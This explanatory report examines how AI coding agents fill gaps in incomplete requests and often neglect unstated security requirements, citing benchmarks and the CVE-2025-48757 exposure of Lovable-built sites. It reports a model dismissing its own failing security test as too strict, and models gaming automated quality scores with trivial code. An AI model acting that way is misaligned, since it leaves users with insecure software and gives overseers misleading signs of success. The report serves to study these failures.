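The other remedy is for the user to keep updating the goal, naming whichever attributes most need improvement at the time. This works if the agent doesn't waste resources and the user checks often enough. The clinic owner could reach 4.47 by asking for features with the first five units and security with the next five. But the owner would have to notice that security was low, and nothing in the frontend shows it.

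### Treating the request as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that an agent should treat its stated objective as evidence about what the designer wanted, not as the definition of success. The agent would interpret that evidence in light of the situations the designer had in mind.

In one example, an engineer called Alice builds a robot that must reach a target. She expects it to encounter grass and dirt, so she rewards it for arriving quickly and for staying off the grass. If the robot then encounters lava, a robot that follows this objective literally might drive straight into it, because the objective gives no reason to avoid lava. But Alice never considered lava, and her objective would have worked equally well on her test ground whether she hated lava or loved it. The robot therefore can't infer her preference from the fact that the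 objective leaves lava out.

In the formal version, the probability that a designer writes a particular objective, given what she truly wants, is

P(stated objective | true objective) ∝ exp(β × V)

Here V is the true value of the behaviour that the stated objective would produce in the setting she designed for, and β measures how good she is at writing objectives. The robot combines this with its prior beliefs to estimate what she wants, then chooses a route that does well even under the worst plausible estimate. In simulations, the robot reliably avoided lava in the simplest versions of the task, but it did less well when it saw the terrain only through a classifier that had not been trained on lava.

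Suppose an agent building a clinic's booking app has learned in training that 99% of clinics want client records to be private. The owner's request doesn't mention privacy. The owner wrote it while picturing one client making one booking, and in that case a private app and a public one behave identically. The owner would have written the same request either way, so after reading it the agent should still be 99% sure that the owner wants the records private. The omission would be evidence of what the owner wants only if the owner had seen the difference. If twenty clients had used a version that showed everybody's bookings, and the owner had still asked for no change, the agent could reasonably become a little less sure.

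This approach depends heavily on the agent's prior. Treating the request as evidence doesn't help an agent that has never come across medical privacy, because it has no better hypothesis to turn to. Caution also has drawbacks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that their robot avoids good surprises, such as a giant pot of gold, as well as bad ones. A coding agent with the same habit might lock the receptionist out of the clients' bookings. The researchers expect follow-up questions to the designer to be an important part of any solution.

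Liu and colleagues tried a similar idea on coding agents. The agents did better when told to treat the instruction as evidence than when they followed it literally, but still did much worse than with a full specification.

### Requests as incomplete contracts

People have long given one another incomplete instructions without disaster. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) explains this with the law and economics of contracts. An ideal contract would specify what each side must do in every situation, but nobody can write one. The parties cannot foresee every situation, cannot always describe or verify the ones they do foresee, and often find it too expensive to try. Sometimes they leave a gap on purpose, to settle when they know more.

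Even a contract that looks complete usually has gaps. In one example, a farmer agrees to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. Taken literally, the contract requires delivery even if a hurricane destroys the crop, and payment even if the peas are rotten. Neither side intends this, and courts and custom supply the missing terms.

Another example compares a robot with a worker, each rewarded only for carrying boxes across a room. When a vase appears in the way, the robot has no reason to avoid it. The worker walks round it because her contract implicitly requires her not to break it, and she knows that if she did, she might have to pay for it, lose her job or feel ashamed.

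A developer hired to build the clinic's app would work under similar implied terms. Health data law, professional custom and the developer's reputation would discourage leaving the records open, whatever the owner's email said. These terms work because the developer knows the norms and has a reason to follow them. A coding agent, unlike the box-carrying robot, probably also knows the norms. But no client can sue it or refuse to hire it again, so whether it applies them unasked depends on its training.

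Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield doubt that developers could solve this by building in a fixed list of values. Whether a worker may break the vase depends on the situation, such as whether the boxes contain equipment that trauma patients urgently need. Similarly, at the clinic, one client must not read another's notes, but two doctors treating the same client may have to share that client's notes. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that an agent needs some way to consult the surrounding norms, as the worker does.

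### Competition or neglect

In software, the first premise of the argument clearly holds, since requests routinely leave out things that matter. The third is weaker. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* calls Russell's remark "not immediately obvious". The remark is plausible when a system pushes a variable as high as possible, but less so when the system only has to bring it to an ordinary value. An agent asked to let clients book appointments can stop once booking works. A request to make the calendar as fast as possible is closer to what the theorem describes, and might lead an agent to remove a permission check that slows down every page.

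The second premise, that security competes with features, holds only in some cases. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) gives the standard economic definition, in which two tasks are substitutes if effort on one makes further effort on the other harder, and complements if it makes further effort easier. An app with no login is easier to use but less private, so convenience and privacy are substitutes there. Tidy code that sends every database query through one function is a complement to both features and security, because it makes new features and access rules easier to add.

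Some evidence suggests that stated requirements compete with unstated ones. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Usability as a Weapon*, added usability demands to small programming tasks that four models had already solved securely. The models then often dropped the secure practice, which nobody had explicitly requested.

| Added demand | Cases in which the code became insecure |
|---|---|
| A new feature, compatible with security | about 82% to 86% |
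| A practical constraint, such as simpler code | about 56% to 61% |
| Usability openly put ahead of security | about 94% to 98% |

Li and colleagues deliberately looked for demands that would have this effect, so ordinary feature requests must cause it less often. The result in the last row of the table is expected if demands compete, because no program could satisfy both. The result in the first row is more surprising. A secure program with the new feature existed, and Li and colleagues counted only flaws in the functions that the old and new versions shared, so the model could have met the demand without giving up security. Their explanation is that models pick up secure habits from example code, without training that explicitly rewards those habits. Security therefore has a low weight to begin with, in Wang and Huang's terms, and any concrete demand in the prompt can outweigh it.

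Other evidence suggests that agents simply neglect security. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 450 programming tasks whose specifications never mention security. For three of four agents, a one-sentence reminder to write secure code raised the share of solutions that were both working and secure by 16 to 22 percentage points, while the share that worked changed by less than 3 points. If security competed with features, the reminder should have noticeably reduced the share that worked. In the square-root example, telling the agent about security moves five units away from features and lowers the stated goal from 3.16 to 2.24.

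Wu and colleagues report two more results that fit neglect of security better than competition between security and features for effort. For most models, secure solutions took about as many steps as working but vulnerable ones of the same size. And when agents had to write a large part of a project rather than fill in one function, fewer of their solutions worked, but the share that both worked and were secure stayed level or rose. If security and features competed, the larger task should have left less effort for security.

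A small change to the example illustrates neglect. Suppose the agent needs only six units of effort to meet the request, and then stops. It leaves four units unused, and the app is worth √6, or 2.45. Using the spare units on security would raise this to 4.45 without taking anything from the features.

These results do not rule out competition for effort. The functional tests only pass or fail, so they would miss a page that became slightly slower or a form that became more awkward to use. Wu and colleagues also suggest that larger tasks give an agent more freedom to choose a safe design, which could hide some of the competition.

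### Training on tests

Agents that write secure code when reminded evidently know something about security, so ignorance alone doesn't explain why they neglect it without a reminder. One possible explanation is how developers train them. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, each attempt receives a score, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. For code, automated tests can provide the score.

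Suppose the tests for a booking app check only that a client can book. Adding access control can't raise an attempt's score, but it can make the attempt fail if a mistake blocks a legitimate booking. If 5% of the attempts with access control contain such a mistake, they score 0.95 on average, against 1 for attempts without it. Over many tasks, training would then slightly discourage the model from adding checks that nobody requested.

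Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe the same problem among people, drawing on work by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom. A school that pays teachers according to test scores encourages them to neglect skills the tests don't measure, such as creative problem-solving. Paying a fixed salary may work better, even though the school could measure the scores accurately.

Adding tests helps, but Wang and Huang argue that it cannot keep up as systems grow, because each pair of tools an agent uses can interact in its own way. Ten tools make 45 pairs, and twenty make 190. If the number of tests grows only in proportion to the number of tools, the tests cover a shrinking share of what can go wrong. The argument assumes that each interaction needs its own test, but in software, one well-placed rule about who may read the database can cover many interactions.

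The evidence that training on tests causes models to neglect unstated requirements is indirect, as Wu and colleagues propose it as a possible cause but do not test it. When their security experts examined failed attempts, they found that one model, Kimi-K3, treated the specification as a complete list of requirements. When its own tests revealed a security problem, it sometimes dismissed the test as too strict and left the problem unfixed. Training a model only to pass the official tests might produce this behavior, but heavy training to follow instructions could also produce it.

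*Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) compared thirteen current models and found that the more capable ones also wrote more secure code. This is some evidence against the idea that training on tests steadily reduces security, although developers may have offset such an effect by also training for security directly.

One such method appears in *SecureCodeRL* (2026), which lowers the reward for code that passes its tests but triggers serious warnings from an automated security scanner. The scanner is also an incomplete measure. Kadam reviewed 628 studies of ways to improve AI-written code and found that models game single automated quality scores, sometimes by writing trivial code. Only 70 studies measured any quality other than the one they set out to improve. When Kadam re-ran many of the methods, those aimed at security reduced scanner warnings far more often than they increased the share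 of programs that both worked and were secure.

### Matching failures to explanations

| Failure in the clinic's app | Best explanation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The owner asks for booking without passwords, and strangers can open bookings | Competition | Convenience and privacy conflict unless somebody finds another design |
| In a new app, any client can fetch another client's booking | Neglect | An access rule would take nothing away from the calendar |
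| The owner asks for a better search box, and the agent replaces a safe database query with an unsafe one | A low weight on security | A safe query could support the same search |
| The agent's own test exposes a leak, and the agent dismisses it because the request does not mention privacy | Training on tests, possibly | The agent noticed the problem but did not treat it as part of the task |

Training explains where an agent's priorities come from, while the other explanations, competition and neglect, describe what the agent does during a job. The same training could therefore explain every row of the table except the first, where even a careful agent would face a conflict.

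These explanations call for different actions. If an agent has merely neglected privacy, the owner can fix most of the problem by mentioning it. If privacy and convenience conflict, somebody still has to choose between them. The owner can't change how a model was trained, so the company that makes it has to address that part.

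## What coding agents do with an incomplete request

A program does something in every situation, whether or not anyone chose that behaviour. The clinic owner's sentence doesn't specify what should happen when two clients want the same slot, but the finished app will either reject one booking or accept both. If the agent never considers the case, the app will probably accept both. An agent that has to deliver a working program therefore settles every detail the request left open, including some it never considered.

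A coding agent fills many of the gaps in a request with habits the model learned in training. If a clinic's owner asks for a booking app, the agent might make every appointment half an hour long because most of the booking apps in its training data did so. It fills other gaps by following the surrounding code. If the clinic already has a client list that identifies people by phone number, the agent will probably identify them the same way in the new app. The agent may also make an explicit guess and record it in a plan or a code comment, but the owner doesn't read the code and may never see it.

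The model also receives text from its harness, the program around it that provides tools, standing instructions and checks. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), a study of several commercial coding agents, describes how they add instructions, tool definitions and background information to a request before the model sees it. The products differ in how they handle autonomy, checking and contact with the user, so the owner's sentence could lead to a question in one product and a finished app in another.

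Before writing code, agents work out where to make a change more reliably than what must remain true afterwards. *A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026) compared three agents' preparatory work with a validated list of what they needed to establish. Averaged over six models, Claude Code covered 80% of the points about where to edit but only 42% of those about constraints and how to check the result. The corresponding figures were 66% and 37% for Codex, and 44% and 25% for OpenCode. These agents were working on existing projects, so they at least had code to consult.

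### How developers want models to read a request

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents that describe how their models should behave. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which announced an earlier version of its document, OpenAI said it wanted models to "understand the user's goals, clarify assumptions and uncertain details". The October 2025 version, *Model Spec* (2025), also aims for sensible defaults and states that these will not suit every user. Users can override many of the defaults, but that helps only if they know about them. The same is true of defaults in an app, since an owner who has never thought about simultaneous bookings will not ask the agent to handle them differently.

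Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the values and behaviour the company intends for Claude, and the company says it "plays a crucial role in our training process". Anthropic wants Claude to show skill and judgment in real-world decisions, and an agent that did this well would keep the clinic's records private without a reminder. A general principle can't settle which details of a booking app are uncertain enough to raise with the owner, so the agent would still have to judge that itself.

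### The payment-retry case

These documents describe what the companies intend. To measure what agents do, Liu and colleagues, most of them at Tsinghua University, built a benchmark called TiGanEval. Its running example is the online shop whose checkout keeps timing out. The owner asks the agent to "Add a retry module to pay again", and an agent that follows the request literally causes trouble as follows:

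1. A customer presses the pay button, and the shop sends the charge to the payment company.
2. The payment company takes the money, but its reply gets lost on the way back.
3. The shop stops waiting and records a timeout, which the owner takes for a failed payment.
4. The new module sends the charge again.
5. The payment company takes the money a second time, and the owner finds out only after customers have paid twice.

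Suppose 100 payments time out and 90 of them had already gone through. The module would recover 10 sales and charge 90 customers twice. It would still pass any test in which the first payment really fails, which is the case the owner had in mind.

An agent that reads the payment records first can make the shop check for an earlier charge before sending another, or it can attach the same identifier to both attempts so that the payment company recognises the second as a repeat. Either way, the customer pays once, and the owner gets a working checkout without understanding the timeouts.

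An agent can learn of a missing requirement when the owner reports the damage after a delivery, or it can find the requirement in the project beforehand. TiGanEval allows both and measures how much agents achieve by each.

### The design of TiGanEval

The benchmark has 40 software engineering tasks and 24 research tasks, each with five true requirements that a program can check. Liu and colleagues had AI agents rewrite the instructions of fully specified tasks as an owner with a partial, sometimes mistaken, understanding might phrase them. Human experts then reviewed and repaired every task. The opening instruction covers none of the five requirements in 39% of tasks, one in 50% and two in 11%. Evidence for each missing requirement remains in the project's code, records or behaviour.

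Liu and colleagues ran each model in three conditions:

- In the literal condition, the agent must treat the owner's words as the complete specification and add nothing.
- In the partial condition, the agent gets the same incomplete instruction but learns that the owner's messages are evidence and may be wrong about causes. It must inspect the project and decide for itself what to deliver.
- In the full condition, the agent has the same guidance as in the partial condition, and the instruction states all five requirements.

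Another model plays the owner. If a delivery fails, this simulated owner is told about one consequence that a user would notice, such as a customer paying twice, and writes a new message about it. It is not given the list of requirements or the agent's score. The agent can deliver up to four times in the literal and partial conditions, but only once in the full condition. It can also ask the simulated owner questions.

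A task counts as a success only if all five requirements hold, as in the product formula. The table gives the percentage of successful tasks for each of the eight frontier models in the study.

| Model | Literal, first delivery | Partial, first delivery | Partial, after up to four deliveries | Full, single delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 3 | 11 | 30 | 64 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 2 | 5 | 28 | 69 |
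| GPT-5.6-Luna | 0 | 3 | 23 | 61 |
| Kimi-K3 | 3 | 22 | 59 | 75 |
| MiMo-v2.6-Pro | 11 | 28 | 63 | 81 |
| MiMo-v2.6-Flash | 6 | 19 | 45 | 83 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 19 | 25 | 61 | 81 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 9 | 11 | 31 | 78 |

With the partial instruction, the agents' first deliveries succeeded 53 to 67 percentage points less often than with the full one. They met 57% of the requirements on average, but all five in only 15% of tasks.

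Every model met a larger share of the requirements when it treated the instruction as evidence than when it executed it literally. The difference was 16 to 34 points on the first delivery and 7 to 24 points after four deliveries. The literal condition is an extreme comparison, because its prompt tells the agent to leave unmet requirements alone even when fixing them would improve the project, and the task builders checked that a literal solution would fail. Commercial agents probably fall somewhere between the two conditions, since few are told to ignore unmet requirements or reminded so pointedly that the user may be wrong.

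### What feedback and planning added

After four deliveries, every frontier model still scored below its own result with a full specification, but the shortfall depended heavily on the kind of task. On the software tasks, Kimi-K3 rose from 30% to 83%, close to its 90% with full instructions. On the research tasks it reached only 21%, against 50% with full instructions. Liu and colleagues explain that an agent can often run software and see a violation on the screen. Violating a research requirement, such as which controls an experiment needs, doesn't cause a crash, so the agent has to find the requirement by reading. The clinic's privacy rule is similar, because an app that shows everybody's records still runs normally.

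Most of the progress after the first delivery came from the owner's complaints. The frontier models fixed 37% to 59% of the requirements behind a complaint by the next delivery, but at most 18% of the remaining ones that nobody had yet reported. Across these models, 40% of the reported requirements still failed after two more deliveries. When the instruction spelled out those failed requirements, the same models met 84% of them, so in most cases they could write the code but had trouble working back from a symptom to the rule behind it.

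In one task, an owner called Marek wants a nightly check that server settings still match an approved list. He states one of the five requirements in his message. GPT-5.6-Luna met only that one at first, and Marek complained that a single continuing problem appeared as several open records. Luna looked up how the project identifies a problem and rewrote the code around that rule, which removed the duplicates and met another requirement that no message had mentioned. By its fourth delivery, Luna had met all five. GPT-5.6-Sol met two requirements at first and never met more. It removed the first symptom Marek reported, but another symptom of the same fault appeared, and Sol then delivered unchanged code twice.

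Liu and colleagues also tested whether a better harness could make up for the missing ability. They gave three models a plan mode, in which the agent first investigates the project without being able to edit it, then writes a plan and carries it out. The success rate on the first delivery stayed at 3% for Luna and fell from 22% to 17% for Kimi-K3 and from 25% to 22% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The agents often stopped investigating too early, so their plans covered only part of the task. This plan mode was one simple design, and a harness that forced the agent to read every record before planning might do better.

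### An audit of 100 failures

Liu and colleagues examined 100 attempts in which agents failed under the partial condition and assigned each failure a main cause. The clinic examples in the table are invented.

| What went wrong | Attempts | What it might look like at the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| The agent replaced a documented rule with one of its own | 25 | The clinic's notes require 24 hours' notice to cancel, and the agent uses 12 |
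| The agent's own run revealed the violation, but no fix followed | 21 | A trial prints two bookings for one slot, and the code stays the same |
| The agent fixed the reported case but not the rule | 11 | The app stops double bookings by clients but still allows them from the receptionist |
| The agent followed the owner's mistaken belief against the records | 10 | The agent adds a second email box, although the log shows a daily sending limit |
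| The agent never ran the test that would have settled the matter | 5 | Nobody tries two bookings at the same moment |
| A repair broke a requirement that had held before | 4 | The new check on bookings stops clients from cancelling |
| The agent broke down, for example by repeating the same step | 24 | The agent reads one file again and again until it runs out of room |

The first five rows of the table cover 72 attempts, all involving evidence that the agent ignored, misused or never gathered. In the first two rows, the project already contained the rule or the agent's own run had exposed the fault, so more access to information would not have helped much. Small open models accounted for 14 of the 24 breakdowns, so breakdowns were much rarer among the frontier models.

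### New applications and newer models

TiGanEval's tasks are synthetic and designed to give the owner an incomplete or mistaken idea. The drop of 53 to 67 points therefore shows how badly such a gap can hurt an agent's performance, but gives little indication of how often ordinary requests fail. The simulated owner is also simpler than a real one, who might reveal requirements gradually or mention something useful in passing.

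The bigger limitation for the clinic is that every true requirement can be found in the project, whereas the clinic's agent has an empty folder. That agent might do worse because it has nothing to read, or better because clinic privacy is a more familiar requirement than the record-keeping rules of Marek's servers.

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the clinic's situation. Its 100 tasks are based on real commissions for new software on the freelance platform Upwork, each paying the freelancer at least $4,000. For two models, it compares an agent that had only the client's incomplete request and some starting files with one that had the complete requirements.

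| Model | Incomplete request, no contact with the client | Complete requirements |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% of tasks passed | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 71% |

The differences of 69 and 66 points are about as large as the biggest in TiGanEval, but they probably overstate the harm to a real client. The tests require inputs and outputs in an agreed form, so an agent that never learned the form could fail them with software the client would have liked.

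SWE-Clar also includes models newer than those in TiGanEval. GPT-6 Astra passed 67% of the tasks, Claude Opus 5 passed 63% and Claude Fable 5.1 passed 60%, compared with 57% for GPT-5.6 Sol. With 100 tasks, differences of this size could easily be due to chance. These agents had also questioned a simulated client before building because Li and colleagues told them to, so their scores are weak evidence of what the newest models do when nobody tells them to ask.

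### How often agents guess, ask or stop

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) recorded how often agents asked for clarification without such an instruction. It used 48 practical tasks, such as setting the permissions on a folder or summarising an access log. Each task had one complete version and six incomplete ones, in which the goal, the context or a constraint was either ambiguous or missing. If the clinic asked for a list of Monday's appointments, the list would be the goal, the location of the current diary would be context, and an order not to open medical notes would be a constraint.

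Huang and colleagues ran five models in each of four harnesses, three times on every version, for 20,160 runs in total. They checked separately whether the agent completed the task and whether it respected the constraints, and counted a run as a success only if it did both.

| Version of the task | Completed | Respected the constraints | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
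| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraint ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Constraint missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

A missing goal usually left the work visibly unfinished. When a constraint was missing, agents finished as often as with complete instructions, but none of the 2,880 runs succeeded. A user who looked only at the finished work would have noticed nothing wrong. No run succeeded partly because the test's designers supplied tools that reached protected information and then removed the rules against using them. An agent could hardly have guessed some of those rules. The clinic's privacy rule would have been easier to guess, but a violation would be just as hard for the owner to see.

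Agents asked for clarification in only about 14% of the runs with incomplete instructions. In the rest, they chose an interpretation and went ahead, stopped without asking a useful question, or hit the five-minute limit. Missing constraints did the most hidden damage, but the published figures imply that agents asked in only roughly 5% to 10% of those runs, compared with about 30% or more of the runs with a missing goal. An agent can hardly start work without a goal, but nothing in the work reveals that a constraint is missing.

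Nobody answered the agents' questions, so an agent that asked and waited usually left the task unfinished. Huang and colleagues estimated how much answers would have helped by replacing the result of each run that contained a question with the same system's average under complete instructions. Answers would have raised the success rate by 24 points when a goal was missing, but by only 3 when a constraint was missing, mainly because the agents rarely asked in that case.

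How often agents asked depended more on the harness than on the model. Agents asked in 27% of incomplete runs in the NullClaw harness, and in 9% to 11% in the other three. The clinic owner picks a product by its name or price and has no easy way to know which kind of harness it uses.

No harness was best for every model. Switching from the OpenClaw harness to NullClaw raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's average success on incomplete tasks by almost 9 points but lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's by 8. Success on complete tasks was also a poor predictor of success on incomplete ones. The two GPT models had the highest success rates when the instructions were complete but the lowest when they were incomplete.

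Repeating a request also gave uneven results. DeepSeek's V4 Flash, the model with the highest average success on incomplete tasks, succeeded at least once in three attempts on 40% of them and in all three attempts on 11%. An owner who got a good app from an incomplete request could easily get a bad one by making the same request again.

### Gaps that appear in the browser

In *Asuka-Bench* (2026), Wang, Sun and colleagues gave agents vague requests for websites and had them build a first version by guessing. Another AI tried each site in a browser, and a simulated user turned the failures into comments for the next round. The benchmark covers 50 websites and 784 test cases weighted by difficulty. Wang and colleagues don't report how often agents asked questions or stopped.

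In Asuka-Bench, six models running in Claude Code had weighted test scores 9 to 18 points lower in the first round when given the vague request instead of a complete specification. TiGanEval's most similar measure, the share of requirements met, fell by 23 to 43 points. The drop was probably smaller in Asuka-Bench partly because its vague requests were fairly informative. The model that wrote them was told to mention every function of the site in about 200 words at most, whereas the clinic owner wrote one sentence.

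Feedback also worked better than in TiGanEval. By the third round, all six models had beaten their single-round score with the complete specification, though this comparison favours the vague request, which came with two extra rounds of work. The comments were also more helpful, because they covered every failed test that the browser had reached, whereas TiGanEval's owner reports one consequence at a time.

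Even so, after three rounds, the best combination, GPT-5.4 in a harness called OpenHands, passed 90% of the weighted tests but met every requirement for only 52% of the sites. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed all 50 sites when Wang and colleagues allowed it eight rounds. Both models date from early 2026, so current ones would probably need fewer rounds.

The harness mattered less in Asuka-Bench than in AM-Bench. Five models ran in both OpenHands and Claude Code, and their average scores on the weighted tests after three rounds were 72.5% and 72.6%. In AM-Bench, a harness could change the result by making an agent more likely to ask a question and wait for an answer, whereas agents in Asuka-Bench received feedback whether or not they had asked for it.

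The agents were best at including the right buttons and lists, worse at making them work, and worst at handling invalid input and unusual cases. After three rounds, they passed 68% to 98% of the tests for visible elements, depending on the model and harness, but 42% to 88% of those for unusual cases. The tests cover only what a user can observe in a browser. The sites have no backend and run on invented data, so a test can check whether a shopper's orders appear on the page, but not whether a stranger could fetch them from a server.

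## Security requirements that the request never mentions

In many AI-built applications, only a set of rules inside the database stops a stranger from downloading everybody's records. A clinic owner who requests such an application never sees those rules and would not think to ask for them.

### Row-level rules

In these applications, the browser sends its requests to a hosted database, with no backend program in between to check them. Lovable, for example, connects its applications to a database service called Supabase.

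The clinic's page contains the database's address and a public key. The key identifies the clinic's project but not the person using it, and as Supabase's *Part Two* acknowledges, anyone can read it in the page's code. According to Supabase's *Securing your data*, the key is safe to expose as long as row-level security is on. Row-level security lets a developer attach rules to a table, and the database checks each row against them before returning it. For the clinic's appointments, a rule could let clients read only the rows whose client number matches their login.

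Suppose the agent left row-level security off:

1. Client number 17 logs in and opens the "My bookings" page.
2. The page asks the database for the appointments whose client number is 17.
3. The database returns two bookings, and the page displays them.
4. A stranger copies the address and key from the page and sends the same request, but without the condition about the client number.
5. The database returns every client's bookings.

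The condition in step 2 looks like access control, but it belongs to the request, and whoever sends the request can change it.

According to Supabase's *Row Level Security*, turning on row-level security blocks the public key from accessing any data until somebody writes rules that allow it. The clinic's table could therefore be in any of four states.

| Row-level security on the appointments | "My bookings" page | What a stranger can read with the public key |
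|---|---|---|
| Off | works | every booking |
| On, with no rules | empty | nothing |
| On, with a rule that lets everyone read | works | every booking |
| On, with a rule that matches rows to logins | works | nothing |

Only the state that locks everybody out produces a visible fault. If the owner reports an empty page, the agent will change the settings until the bookings appear. They appear in three of the states, and two of those leave the table open to strangers.

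### CVE-2025-48757

This fault occurred in many real applications. Palmer (2025) describes how it was discovered in *Statement on CVE-2025-48757*. Palmer worked for Replit, a competitor of Lovable. On 20 March 2025, Palmer was looking at Linkable, a site built with Lovable that turned LinkedIn profiles into personal websites. Palmer changed one request and retrieved the site's whole user table, including about 500 email addresses.

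The next day, Palmer and a colleague ran a script on 1,645 projects from Lovable's showcase. The script opened each homepage, recorded the requests it sent, and altered them to retrieve everything in the table. It found 303 open addresses on 170 sites (10.3% of the projects). These addresses exposed names, phone numbers, payment details and the secret keys that site owners used to pay for other services.

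The script probably missed some vulnerable sites, because it scanned only homepages and never logged in. It may also have counted a few tables that their owners meant to be public, since Palmer does not describe checking for that. Palmer's employer had a commercial interest in the result, but an engineer from another company independently found the same fault in April and extracted home addresses and personal debts from showcase sites.

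Partial rules did not fully protect a site either. When Palmer returned to Linkable in May, the site had working rules for logged-in users, but a request with the login removed bypassed them. Palmer used such a request to add a record marked as paid without paying. Lovable had introduced a security scan in April, but by Palmer's account it checked only whether a table had any rule, not whether the rule was correct.

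The fault is now listed in the public catalogue of known software flaws. NIST's *CVE-2025-48757 Detail* (2025) attributes it to an insufficient row-level security policy that let attackers read or write the database tables of generated sites without logging in. GCVE (2025), another vulnerability database, lists its severity as 9.3 out of 10.

The entry is also labeled "disputed". Lovable objected that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting the data in their own application. But in *The hottest new vibe coding startup may be a sitting duck*, Albergotti (2025) quotes posts from April in which the company called sites built with its service "pretty much guaranteed to be secure" and promised to help users who knew nothing about security. In the same posts, the company warned that a badly configured database could expose data and suggested a human security review for anything sensitive.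 After the flaw became public, the company wrote that it was "not yet where we want to be in terms of security".

A clinic owner who accepts responsibility for the clinic's data still cannot check whether software follows a security rule that nobody has told them about. Even experts find these rules difficult. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Albergotti that an application should decide what each user may see and fetch only that. He said that "the odds of doing it correctly are extremely low" when users connect directly to the database.

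Supabase has since changed its defaults. In projects created since 30 May 2026, the public interface cannot reach new tables until somebody grants access, according to Supabase's *Breaking Change* (2026). The clinic's booking page needs that access, so the agent must still grant it and write correct row-level rules.

### Working code and secure code

Row-level rules are one of many security requirements that users leave out. In October 2026, Wu and colleagues released the Last Secure Code Benchmark (LSCBench), which they used to measure how often agents meet such requirements. They began with 150 vulnerabilities. Of these, 115 came from public records of flaws in real projects, and security experts adapted the other 35 from flaws in their own companies' code.

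For each vulnerability, the researchers removed the faulty code from the project at three scales: one or a few functions, whole files, or a large part of the project. This produced 450 tasks. The agent receives a description of what the missing code should do, with no mention of security, and writes a replacement. Hidden functional tests then check whether the replacement works, and hidden security tests carry out the original attack on the running program.

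Wu and colleagues also ran the security tests on vulnerable code with the fix pasted in as a comment. This code would pass a test that only searched for the right words, so they dropped any task where it passed.

| Model | Working code | Working and secure code | Vulnerabilities avoided at all three scales, in working code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 25.1% | 12.0% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 8.0% |
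| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 8.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 7.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 6.7% |
| Kimi-K3 | 91.3% | 16.4% | 2.0% |

Claude Fable 5 produced code that passed the functional tests for 410 of the 450 tasks, but 297 of those programs (about 72%) were vulnerable to the attack. A user who accepted every program that passed the functional tests would have accepted all 297.

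The six models often succeeded on different tasks. The best single model wrote working and secure code for 113 tasks, while at least one of the six did so for 198. Asking a second model to review the code might therefore catch some of the flaws, but no model succeeded on the other 252 tasks.

The agents' own testing did little to reveal the flaws. In one task, Kimi-K3 had to rebuild a feature that imports settings from an uploaded archive. It wrote a test program, found that a corrupt archive would wrongly count as a success, fixed that, and finished with 33 passing checks, none of which used a malicious archive. The hidden tests used malicious archives that made the server create files and contact an outside address. Two other models avoided the problem by choosing a safer setting in the same software library.

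These success rates do not measure how much of all AI-written code is secure. Every task comes from a place where programmers had already made a security mistake, whereas much ordinary code gives no chance to make one. Wu and colleagues also chose the hardest public vulnerabilities first, judging difficulty by the size of the repair and of the project.

Memorization may also have lowered the scores. In failed attempts, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol often reproduced the original project's code, including the vulnerability. An agent that builds a new app for the clinic has no single original to reproduce, though it may have learned the same insecure patterns from many other projects.

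Alibaba's Qwen team helped build the benchmark and used its own model, Qwen3.8-Max, to write the tests and descriptions. The model ranked third at writing working and secure code, so its role in building the benchmark gave it no obvious advantage.

### Local checks and unstated policies

Agents met some kinds of security requirement far more often than others. The last column of the table combines all six models.

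| Weakness | What a secure program must do | Vulnerabilities | Working and secure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | check that an item exists before reading it | 24 | 34.3% |
| Paths and files | keep uploaded files inside the right folder | 24 | 24.3% |
| Injection | stop a user's text from running as a command | 40 | 23.9% |
| Deserialization | load uploaded data without running code hidden in it | 7 | 19.0% |
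| Access control | decide who may do what | 24 | 18.3% |
| Input validation | decide which inputs to reject | 16 | 14.6% |
| Server-side request forgery | decide which addresses the server may fetch | 7 | 2.4% |
| Information exposure | decide which data to withhold | 8 | 0.7% |

Wu and colleagues explain this ordering by where an agent could learn that protection is needed. For memory safety, the agent can usually see the need in the code it is working on. In one task, an image library had to follow references from one image to another until it reached an ordinary image. A malicious file can include an image that should refer to another but doesn't, and code that fails to check for this reads memory it should not access.

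Five of the six models avoided this flaw. Qwen3.8-Max wrote a loop that stops when the list of references is empty, though the record of its work contains no mention of an attack. A careful programmer would write the loop that way for reliability alone.

At the other end of the table, the protection depends on a policy that can't be inferred from the code. LocalAI, a program for running AI models, lets users supply an address from which the server fetches a list of models. The address may point to a file on the server's disk. The repaired version does not read local files outside the models folder. When the agents had to rewrite the function that fetches the address, all six produced code that would read any file, including the server's list of user accounts.

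The missing protection was a single check, but nothing in the function showed which files a user should be able to read, so an agent had to think about who would use the server and what they might try. The clinic's app requires similar decisions. A doctor may need to read a client's medical notes while the receptionist needs only the appointment times, but the database stores both as ordinary columns in a table.

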